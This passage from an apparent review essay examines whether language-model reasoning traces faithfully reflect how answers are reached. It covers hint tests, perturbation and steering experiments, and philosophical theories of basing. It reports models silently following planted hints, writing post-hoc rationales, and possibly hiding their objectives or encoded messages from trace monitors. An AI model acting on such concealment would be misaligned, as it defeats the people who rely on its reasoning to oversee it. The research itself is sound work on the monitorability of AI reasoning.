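In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may just be keeping the answer short. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

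Newer models still follow hints silently, without acknowledging them in their reasoning traces. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each could already answer. A model may choose the hinted option by chance, so they subtracted how often it did so without a hint. When the hint gave an answer in the metadata, silent following exceeded this baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint was a rule from which the model had to calculate the answer, the excess was only 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. The models may have been unable to use such a hint without writing out the calculation, or they may have been less inclined to use it at all, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.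 Closed models also provide a summary instead of the trace, which may have omitted some acknowledgments.

A system can score perfectly on the hint test without becoming much more faithful overall. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a program wrapped around a model can reach 100%, provided that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and that a second model correctly identifies whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score counts only answers that the hint changed, so the program only has to prevent unacknowledged hints from changing answers. That would help anyone worried about hidden influences, but the score would still be 100% if the model had made up every other step in the trace.

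### Changing the steps

The hint test alters the question and leaves the trace alone. Perturbation tests do the opposite. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrase the beginning and let the model continue.
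- Replace the whole trace with dots.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its trace. In the question, 30% of all "Huhulians" owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its trace to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, got 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

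The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, unlike in the New York University experiment, where the model was specially trained to use them. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

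Larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks, but this may be because they already knew more of the answers. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* with a thought experiment. Someone asks you which language most people in Paris speak. A machine then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of your answer, and you say "French". A perturbation test would count you as unfaithful for ignoring "your" reasoning, even though you would never have reasoned that way.

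Later experiments support the idea that difficulty matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct traces from three small open models, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
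|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures for the puzzles are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's puzzle traces, two human annotators found error-following in 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same.

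The low figures for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained for reasoning, are hard to interpret. A model may reach the right answer because it ignores the altered step, or because it reads the step and corrects the error, writing something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". The final answer is the same in both cases, although in the second the model is using its trace carefully. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases, but the share of right answers that the judge attributed to ignoring the step varied from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

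The layout of a trace can also distort test results. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions that ended with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption cut accuracy by only 4 points, because the model had mostly been copying that line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line after correct working in 63–100% of cases, but one of 32 billion did so only about 1% of the time. The Huhulian trace also ended with an answer line, though that model was far larger than any Garcia tested.

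Even a flawless perturbation test would measure whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace is accurate. As nostalgebraist points out, either can be true without the other. A model might find the factors of 91 in a single pass, write them down and then give its answer. Deleting this trace wouldn't change the answer, because the model could find the factors again, even though the trace was an accurate account of its method. The answer might also depend on a trace in which the model has encoded a second message within the visible argument.

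Hints test completeness for a single cause, while perturbations test relevance and dependence, so the two kinds of test can disagree about one trace without either being faulty. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar point about its three measures, which are logically independent. For example, an answer may need the trace even though the trace omits something important from the prompt.

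### Intervening on the computation

A more direct check is to change the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their account of the feature had been wrong, the experiment would probably have exposed it. But this check takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

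Anthropic has since developed a less resource-intensive method, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld object that a successful rebuild shows only that the description identifies the activation, as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. The description could be wrong about what the activation does and still allow a successful rebuild. Training a model to put its activations into words therefore leaves the same problem as reasoning traces, because someone still has to check whether the words are true.

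### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Under the hint test, a trace that leaves out the hint counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may only be incomplete. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, and a trace has to compress it into a sequence of sentences, so the trace will omit some causes even if everything it includes is accurate.

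The hint test classified at least 80% of the traces from three small models as unfaithful, reproducing the usual result. Those traces were then put through other tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces that could be checked contained a step that changed the model's answer when the model was trained to forget it. This is evidence that such traces are not pure decoration, but it doesn't rebut the hint test, because it shows that a step was relevant, not that the trace was complete.

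Their new measure, *faithful@k*, asks whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generate 128 traces for a question and keep the n traces whose answer switches to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from the n mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The final score is the average over all questions. If 2 traces out of 10 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 20% and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

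When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. The scores of all three hardly rose when the hints were in the metadata or were black squares marking an option. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, improved with every kind of hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would keep omitting the hint however many times it tried.

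The rise in faithful@k with k is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula guarantees it whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the worry that they are picking out lucky runs by arguing that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But it wouldn't if the chances of mentioning each hint were very different. Suppose a model mentions the professor in 20% of its traces and the metadata in 0.1%, at random each time. At k = 16 it would score 97% for the professor and under 2% for the metadata, which is much like the reported pattern.

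More attempts also don't make each trace less compressed, so the measure doesn't directly test whether the hint was left out for lack of space. Mentioning a professor takes only a few words. The model that judged the traces was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, but that doesn't correct the faithful@k scores.

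Their best evidence comes from swapping traces. They took a trace that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention the hint, and put it after the same question without the hint. If this raises the probability of the hinted answer from, say, 10% to 40%, the hint has an *indirect effect* of 30 percentage points through the trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, so part of the hint's effect on the answer came through the trace.

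This establishes that the answer depends partly on the trace, but the trace may still mislead. A model could argue for C because the professor said C, and that argument could then make it more likely to answer C. Every step would be relevant, but a reader would still not know why the model argued for C. The only causes Barez and colleagues require a trace to disclose are the critical ones, and a hint that reverses the answer surely qualifies. Leaving out the hint is therefore unfaithful by their definition, though this is a different failure from inventing steps that played no part in the answer.

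### What people leave out of their explanations

Nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect a model's explanation to be complete when they don't expect that of a person's. A decision can depend on a vast number of factors. The person who made it may be unaware of some and would need far too many words to list the rest. Listeners understand that an explanation leaves some factors out.

Barez and colleagues agree that people rationalise, but give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard. First, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, but people often rely on a model's trace without any such check. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of the trace, and people don't normally go through anything similar. Third, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations more freely than anyone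 may inspect a person's thoughts, so matching the trace to the computation is a reasonable technical goal.

The comparison with people also supports a stricter view than nostalgebraist's. A teacher wouldn't mind if a student didn't mention that she was tired or had seen a similar problem last year, but would object if she changed her answer because a professor told her the solution and then handed in a derivation as her own. People tolerate the omission of background causes much more readily than the omission of the cause that changed the answer, such as the hint in a hint test.

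*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a standard that bears on this dispute, although the paper is about models that explain human decisions, not their own. Wang distinguishes between predicting what someone will choose, generating a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining it by identifying what produced or shaped it. Accurate predictions and plausible rationales don't add up to an explanation, because a model could predict a choice and then write a persuasive rationale without identifying what produced or shaped it.

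Wang wants researchers to do four things before they credit a model with an explanation: state exactly what it explains, rule out systems that merely rationalise, use a test suited to the claim, and limit the claim to the tasks and people they studied. For example, if a model's explanation is that someone refused a bet for fear of losing money, researchers could present the same bet as a gain and see whether the choice changes as the explanation predicts.

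The requirement to rule out rationalisers also applies to a model's account of its own answer. A rising faithful@k curve doesn't meet it, since a rationaliser that occasionally mentions the professor would produce one too. The indirect effect is better evidence because it rules out a trace that has no influence on the answer. But it doesn't rule out a model that first adopts the hinted answer and then writes arguments that make it more likely to give that answer. Under Wang's standard, many traces would count as rationales that affect the answer, but not as explanations of why the model gave it.

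### Faithful traces that argue badly

In the Huhulian example, the altered trace did well on the perturbation test because the model used a false figure and reached a wrong answer. If the model had been better at spotting the mistake, it would have seemed less faithful.

The hint test can also reward bad arguments. Dhoot and colleagues ran it on successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. After the stage in which the model learned from example responses, it often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the planted answer was different, and openly switched to it. Such a trace gets full marks for acknowledging the hint, but it fails as a justification because it contains good reasons to reject its own conclusion.

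*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tests for a more general relation between faithfulness and correct answers. For each step in a trace, it identifies the smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows, given the question. It measures how much the model's prediction of the step also depends on the rest of the trace, and counts this extra dependence as unfaithful. If earlier steps supply 10 bits of information and 3 of them come from outside that set, the trace is 30% unfaithful. In mathematics and in questions that combine several facts, models were less certain of their answers when the extra dependence was greater, but its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent. Because the measure takes the question as given, it isn't designed to detect the use of a hint in the prompt.

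A good argument can also fail on completeness. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate the sum with others that work like a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That explanation leaves out the lookup features, so it is a poor guide to the computation. But it is enough to justify the answer 95, because 6 + 9 is 15 and the tens, with the carried 1, come to 9.

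## Whether the answer is based on the reasons stated

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum, that it carried the one, gave a good reason for the answer 95 but a poor account of the computation. On many theories of justification, it also matters whether the answer is based on the reason given. This basing requirement is part of doxastic justification but not propositional justification, so a normative grade can depend on a descriptive fact about the model.

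Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence that a Mr Mansour is guilty, and he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows he is guilty, but it is surprisingly hard to say what Miss Not lacks. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, point out that when a person already has good evidence for a belief, basing the belief on that evidence makes it no likelier to be true. They explain the importance of proper basing in terms of luck. Miss Not, for example, would also have believed an innocent man guilty if he had looked the same.

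Likewise, a mathematician who only checks a model's proof doesn't need to know whether the model based its answer on the reasons it stated. This does matter to a user who takes a good trace as a sign that the model will answer later questions correctly.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the missing connection is causal. Suppose the finance minister who taxed sugary drinks does care about child obesity, but brought in the tax only to help her husband's company. She has both aims, and each makes the tax reasonable from her point of view, so something else must make one of them the reason she acted. The commentary *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quotes his remark that someone can have a reason and act, and yet "this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson's answer is that only her concern for the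 company caused her to act. According to the commentary, his main argument is that there is no real alternative to a causal account, so a good non-causal account would undermine it.

Davidson was writing about actions, but most theories of basing treat beliefs the same way. On the causal theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a reason can sustain a belief even if it didn't start it. For example, someone who guessed that 91 is not prime can later come to believe it because of its factors.

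### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself recognised that causation isn't enough. Brewer retells his example of an exhausted climber who is holding her partner on a rope and wants to be rid of his weight. She realises that she could do this by letting go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and her realisation caused her to release him, but she didn't do it for that reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The man who saw Aline and spilled his coffee is an example involving belief.

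A trace can also cause an answer in a deviant way, through something other than the reasons it states. Suppose a trace argues well for option B and mentions the letter six times, and the model answers B only because the letter appears so often. The argument caused the answer, but the model would also have answered B if the trace had mentioned the letter six times while rejecting that option.

Kevin McCain proposed in 2012 that only direct causes of a belief can be its basis. This handles the coffee example, because seeing Aline affected the man's belief about his shirt only through the spill. But it also implies, awkwardly, that if Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t is based on q but not on p. By this standard, the answer to a fifty-step problem might be based only on the last step, although it depends on the others. Requiring a direct cause also doesn't help with the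 repeated letter, because the text affects the answer without any intervening accident.

Other theories don't require the reason to be an actual cause. On the dispositional account, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing that reason (summarised in Bondy 2017, *Epistemic basing relation*). This comes close to describing an experiment that could be run on a model. Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory also counts a reason that would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been absent.

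Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing. If she had held her beliefs about the length and the period without making the measurement, she could have inferred the length from the period. Swain's theory then seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, when she actually inferred the period from the length.

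On *doxastic* theories, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. Like the taking condition, these theories have trouble with small children. They also have trouble with the case of Ezekiel, who accepts whatever his cult leader tells him. When the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, Ezekiel agrees, but this doesn't make his belief that it is raining based on his belief in God.

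### The lawyer and the tarot cards

Keith Lehrer devised the best-known objection to causal theories in 1971. A man has committed seven murders, and everyone, including his lawyer, believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that he recognizes as proof of the client's innocence. But the crimes are so horrible that he badly wants to believe the murderer of all eight victims has been caught. The argument alone could not overcome that desire, and he remains convinced of his client's innocence only because of the cards.

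Lehrer thought the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, a belief can be based on a reason that neither causes nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman disagreed. When he clearly imagined that the cards alone determined the lawyer's belief, calling the belief justified seemed wrong to him.

Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer’s Inference*, defend Lehrer with a simpler case. A lawyer works for a group of brain scientists who have prevented the evidence about her client from having any effect on whether she believes him innocent. She studies the evidence carefully, recognises that it supports his innocence, and believes he is innocent. Bondy and Carter say that she has inferred his innocence from the evidence, and that this is enough for her belief to be based on it.

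They rely on a strict version of the taking condition, in which a person making an inference must regard her belief in the evidence as a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. This version is meant to keep a case from Ram Neta from counting as inference. Roderick, a dying philosopher, learns that his one achievement was a failure. He believes that this would make his life worthless, falls into despair, and comes to believe, because of that despair, that his life was worthless. He believes the premise, the conclusion and the link between them, but he hasn't inferred the conclusion from the premise.

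Bondy and Carter challenge causal theorists to explain why it should matter that the evidence has no effect, if the lawyer's inference is otherwise normal. One answer is that she would have believed in her client's innocence even if the evidence had proved him guilty. Bondy and Carter partly accept this kind of worry, allowing that Lehrer's lawyer may lack knowledge because he could easily have drawn a different card.

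The case may also be impossible. It is hard to understand how the lawyer could accept the premises, see that they prove innocence, and still not believe the conclusion. Perhaps he believed it as soon as he understood the argument, and the cards only allowed him to admit it. In that case his belief does rest on the evidence.

Even if no person could be in the lawyer's position, a model can be in a similar one. When a model recalls that 91 is not prime and then writes out the factors, the recall corresponds to the cards and the trace corresponds to the proof. But Lehrer stipulates that the lawyer appreciates the proof, whereas a correct line in a trace doesn't establish that the model registers any connection between that line and its answer. Even someone who agrees with Lehrer would therefore need evidence that the model registers such a connection before concluding that it bases its answer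 on that line.

Goldman's verdict seems better suited to grading traces, because a user who asks whether the answer rests on the reasons wants to know whether the model would have answered differently if the reasons had been bad. The lawyer would have reached the same conclusion even if the reasons had been bad.

### Good evidence badly used

An answer can be based on good reasons and still not be doxastically justified. In one of Turri's examples, a juror trusts the evidence only because of what she read in tea leaves. Someone who thinks that basing a belief on good reasons is enough to justify it might object that the tea leaves have become part of her basis, so Turri gives another example with no extra premise. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these two facts alone that the Spurs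 will win. Ponens reasons in the ordinary way, but Lacy follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises.

Lacy bases his belief on the right reasons, but the belief doesn't seem justified. Turri compares him to a carpenter who has excellent wood and tools but uses them badly. Turri concludes that a claim is propositionally justified for someone because she has some way of coming to believe it that would make her belief doxastically justified, which reverses the order of explanation philosophers have accepted. On this view, good reasons are good for her partly because she can use them well.

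The same fault can go unnoticed when a model concludes from 91 = 7 × 13 that 91 is not prime. The model might be treating any number written as a product as not prime. Its answer would then depend on the factors, and deleting or altering them might change it. But the model would also conclude from 31 = 1 × 31 that 31 is not prime. To find out whether a model uses its reasons properly, a grader has to test it with premises of the same form that don't support the conclusion.

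### How much a trace can leave out

An answer can be based on the reasons stated in a trace even if the trace is not completely faithful. Suppose a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that a professor favours option B. The trace contains an argument for B that depends on one key step, with no mention of the professor. The researcher runs the question 100 times with the hint, 100 times without it, and 100 times with the hint but with the key step altered. The figures below are invented.

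| Runs out of 100 that end in B (invented figures) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 90 | 90 |
| Without the hint | 85 | 10 |
| With the hint and the key step altered | 20 | 88 |

In Case A, 5 fewer runs give the same answer when the hint is removed, and 70 fewer do when the step is altered. The answer therefore rests largely on the stated reason, even though the trace leaves out a minor influence. In Case B, the drop is 80 runs for removing the hint and 2 for altering the step, so the answer doesn't rest on the stated argument, though that argument may be just as good.

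A hint test would score both cases at zero, because no trace acknowledges the hint. That score would be fair for the answers the hint changed, but those are a small minority in Case A, and we would learn nothing about the other answers from it.

The drop of 70 runs in Case A is strong evidence of dependence, but the dependence could still be deviant, since the alteration might have confused the model. A careful researcher would change the step so that it supported a particular other option, say D, and check that most of the lost answers went to D rather than scattering at random. The figures also describe the model's tendencies over many runs, so they can't rule out that the hint decided the answer in any particular run.

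No specific number of runs marks the point at which an answer becomes based on a reason. If altering the step had reduced the count from 90 to 60, the step would still have contributed, and a causal theory can count a contributing cause as part of the basis. A grader could reasonably report the size of the effect instead of a yes or no.

### Two reasons that are each enough

In *overdetermination*, an effect has two or more causes that would each have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, which will stand if someone removes either the middle leg or the other four. A person can have two such reasons for a belief, and her belief is then based on both.

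Changing one thing at a time can mislead a researcher when the answer is overdetermined. In a third invented case, B appears in 90 runs with the hint, 90 without it and 90 with the step altered, but in only 15 when the researcher removes the hint and alters the step together. Each test on its own suggests that whatever was changed was irrelevant. McCain's definition allows for this because it depends on whether the reasons would be enough if every other direct cause were absent.

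The 10 runs without the hint suggest that the stated reason in Case B is not a spare leg of this kind, but the model may have failed to think of the argument in those runs. To check, the researcher could put the original trace after the question without the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their swapping experiment. The argument would be enough by itself if B rose to 85, but not if B stayed near 10.

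The middle leg might also be slightly too short to touch the table, so that it carries no weight until the other legs are gone. Swain would count such a reason as part of the basis, but a strict causal theorist wouldn't. An experiment that removes the other legs can't distinguish a short leg from one that was sharing the weight all along.

### When a model settles on its answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when an answer becomes fixed inside a model, using nine open models and seven sets of problems. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal state partway through its computation into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed once it gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. Separately, a program checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

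The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on questions that test knowledge as well as reasoning. For example, if a ten-step trace states its answer at step 8 but the model is committed to it from step 2, the measures disagree at steps 2 to 7, so agreement is 40%.

Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were steps that came after the commitment had stabilised and hardly changed it. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

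The 61.9% measures only timing, not the share of reasoning that is genuine. A model that commits to an answer at step 2 may do so because of a decisive reason at step 1. The later steps may then check the answer or explain it to the reader. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy more. One would expect the opposite if low agreement meant that the trace contributed nothing to the answer.

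Reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already fixed is called *post-hoc*. Lanham and colleagues noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports distinguishing the two. Models most often gave the same answer with and without a trace when their initial belief was strong, but unfaithful traces were more common when it was weak.

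In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that answers can depend on the reasoning steps. They cut traces from three open reasoning models after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, the boundary came 43–68% of the way through the trace on average, depending on the task. For a Gemma 4 model, it came after only 13–23%.

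They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer at that point, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary instead, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. The answer therefore depended much more on the steps before the boundary than on those after it.

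When half of the numbers in the later steps were altered, the model kept its answer only 72% of the time, so errors in those steps could still change it. Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces that did little to increase the model's confidence and traces for questions it could answer correctly without one. Their results therefore show that an answer can depend on a trace, but not how often this happens in general.

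### Steering the answer and editing the steps

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models had settled on an answer before writing anything. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the activations just before the trace. On most tasks, the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time, where 50% is chance. It did so only 69–88% of the time on logical deduction, the task on which writing a trace generally helped most.

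They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, more so than pushing them in a random direction. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about sport wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reached the wrong conclusion. Other steered traces stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One would expect these faults if the model were choosing its reasons to fit the answer. In the terms used earlier, the Messi trace fails on premises and the others fail on support, so a grader who knew the subject could catch both without looking inside the model.

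When the early answer is right, the same process can produce a trace with no errors. But an early answer can still have a good basis. A person who knows that Messi plays football can also answer before explaining why, and her explanation may state the fact she relied on. Steering also acted on the model throughout the trace, so the results show the effect of a strong push towards an answer but don't show how often models work this way without one. Cox and colleagues found that steering rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model they tested.

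Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested individual steps in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave gpt-oss-20b addition problems with two three-digit numbers, along with traces that added one digit at a time. They then changed a digit in one step and checked whether the model's next result followed the change. On average, it did 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the line before, it gave the original sum about half the time.

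When they let the model continue freely after the change, it usually detected the error. In a sample of 60 continuations that they labelled by hand, it openly corrected the error in 73.3%, followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%, gave the right answer without acknowledging that it had abandoned its working in 13.3%, and made the error look deliberate in 10%. As an example of the last group, after one altered step in 252 + 175, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which equals 427 but is a strange way to calculate it, so the model had apparently already computed the answer.

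Kang and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the steps mattered less than half the time. They repeated the experiment, but changed the number inside the network, at different layers, instead of in the text. Changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the next result, while earlier or later changes usually didn't. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect a faulty number and make the model compute the sum another way. So the model may normally use the written step unless someone has tampered with it.

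The model uses the backup route only when the others fail, so a perturbation test can underestimate how often the answer is based on the stated steps. The 88 in Case B might include runs in which the model would have used the step if the researcher had left it alone. A researcher who finds that altering a step doesn't change the answer should therefore look for a backup before calling the step a rationalisation. Kang and colleagues studied easy sums that the model could often do without any steps, so backups may be rarer on problems that require steps.

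### Good cases for incompatible answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used neither hints nor altered traces to test whether a model bases its answer on the reasons it states. They asked 15 production models and one pretrained model pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one correct answer is yes and the other is no. They asked each question separately.

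Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It pointed out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs, though the same reasoning should have led to yes. In one of those runs, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

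If the model had based its first answer on the hemispheres and applied that reason consistently, it would have answered "yes" to the second question. Something else seems to have favoured "no", and the model produced an argument to fit. A grader who saw only one of the traces might not suspect this.

Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions. They flagged a pair if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no answers on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The method can't detect answers that are consistent across both versions but not based on the stated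 reasons, so a low rate doesn't show that the unflagged answers were based on those reasons.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls. If a model gives a film different release dates in the two traces, each answer may be based on the date it recalled, and the fault would then be in a premise. They reply that the facts change in a systematic direction, and that probes can partly detect the leaning before the trace begins. The river example is harder to explain by recall, because the model gave the same locations both times and changed only its standard for what counts as south.

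### What people say about their own choices

People also give reasons that didn't influence them. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the researchers suggested that position might have influenced them, almost all denied it.

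In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested what they called *choice blindness*. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many answered by describing features of the face in front of them, including some that the face they had chosen didn't have.

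The stockings experiment resembles Case B, with position acting as the hint. The photograph experiment is even clearer evidence, because people can't have chosen a face for a feature that only the rejected face had. But in both experiments people explained their choice after making it, and either the options differed little or people had little reason to think hard about them. The experiments don't show that an accountant's total isn't based on the figures she adds. Unlike these explanations, a trace comes early enough to influence the answer.

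### Whether language models systematically lack basing

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. He had a model try to improve results in two technical tasks and explain each change. In the first task, it chose settings to make computer programs run faster. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In the second, it adjusted the training of a neural network. 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped.

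In one example from the first task, the model predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. In an example from the second task, the model correctly diagnosed why training was unstable, but its remedy left the network's error on test data about 50% higher. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model did not base its actions on its explanations.

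Comparing how often explanations are right with how often actions succeed doesn't show whether the actions depend on the explanations. Someone can act on a false explanation and succeed by luck, as when a doctor prescribes an effective drug but misunderstands why it works. The model's change may likewise have been based on its prediction of fewer cache misses, even though that prediction was wrong. Someone can also act on a correct diagnosis but choose the wrong treatment.

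Chacón Sartori also reports that the model did worse when it received more feedback, and argues that an agent that based its outputs on evidence would improve. But in Turri's example, Mr Lacy bases his belief on excellent evidence and still uses that evidence terribly. So the model may have based its outputs on the feedback but lacked the skill to use it well.

The word "systematically" is also too strong for two tasks. Chacón Sartori himself says that they show this can happen, not how common it is. In experiments by Scalena and colleagues, altering the numbers before the commitment boundary changed many answers, which is evidence against a general lack of basing. Experiments by Cox and colleagues suggest that basing varies with the task, since the early answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction. A fairer claim is that models often write good reasons that their answers aren't based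 on, especially when they can answer without those reasons.

His two tasks could still provide a proper test. A researcher could replace the model's diagnosis with a different one before it chose a remedy, and see whether the remedy fitted the new diagnosis. If the model kept choosing the original remedy, and the researcher had ruled out a backup route, that would be good evidence that its actions weren't based on its explanations.

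## Whether a model can have reasons and answer for them

Suppose a researcher swapped the diagnosis in a model's trace and the model's remedy changed to fit. This would show that the remedy depends on the diagnosis, but not that the model chose it for a reason. A thermostat's behaviour depends on the temperature, and hardly anyone thinks one acts for reasons. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to robots, whose programming and surroundings explain what they do without showing that they act for reasons.

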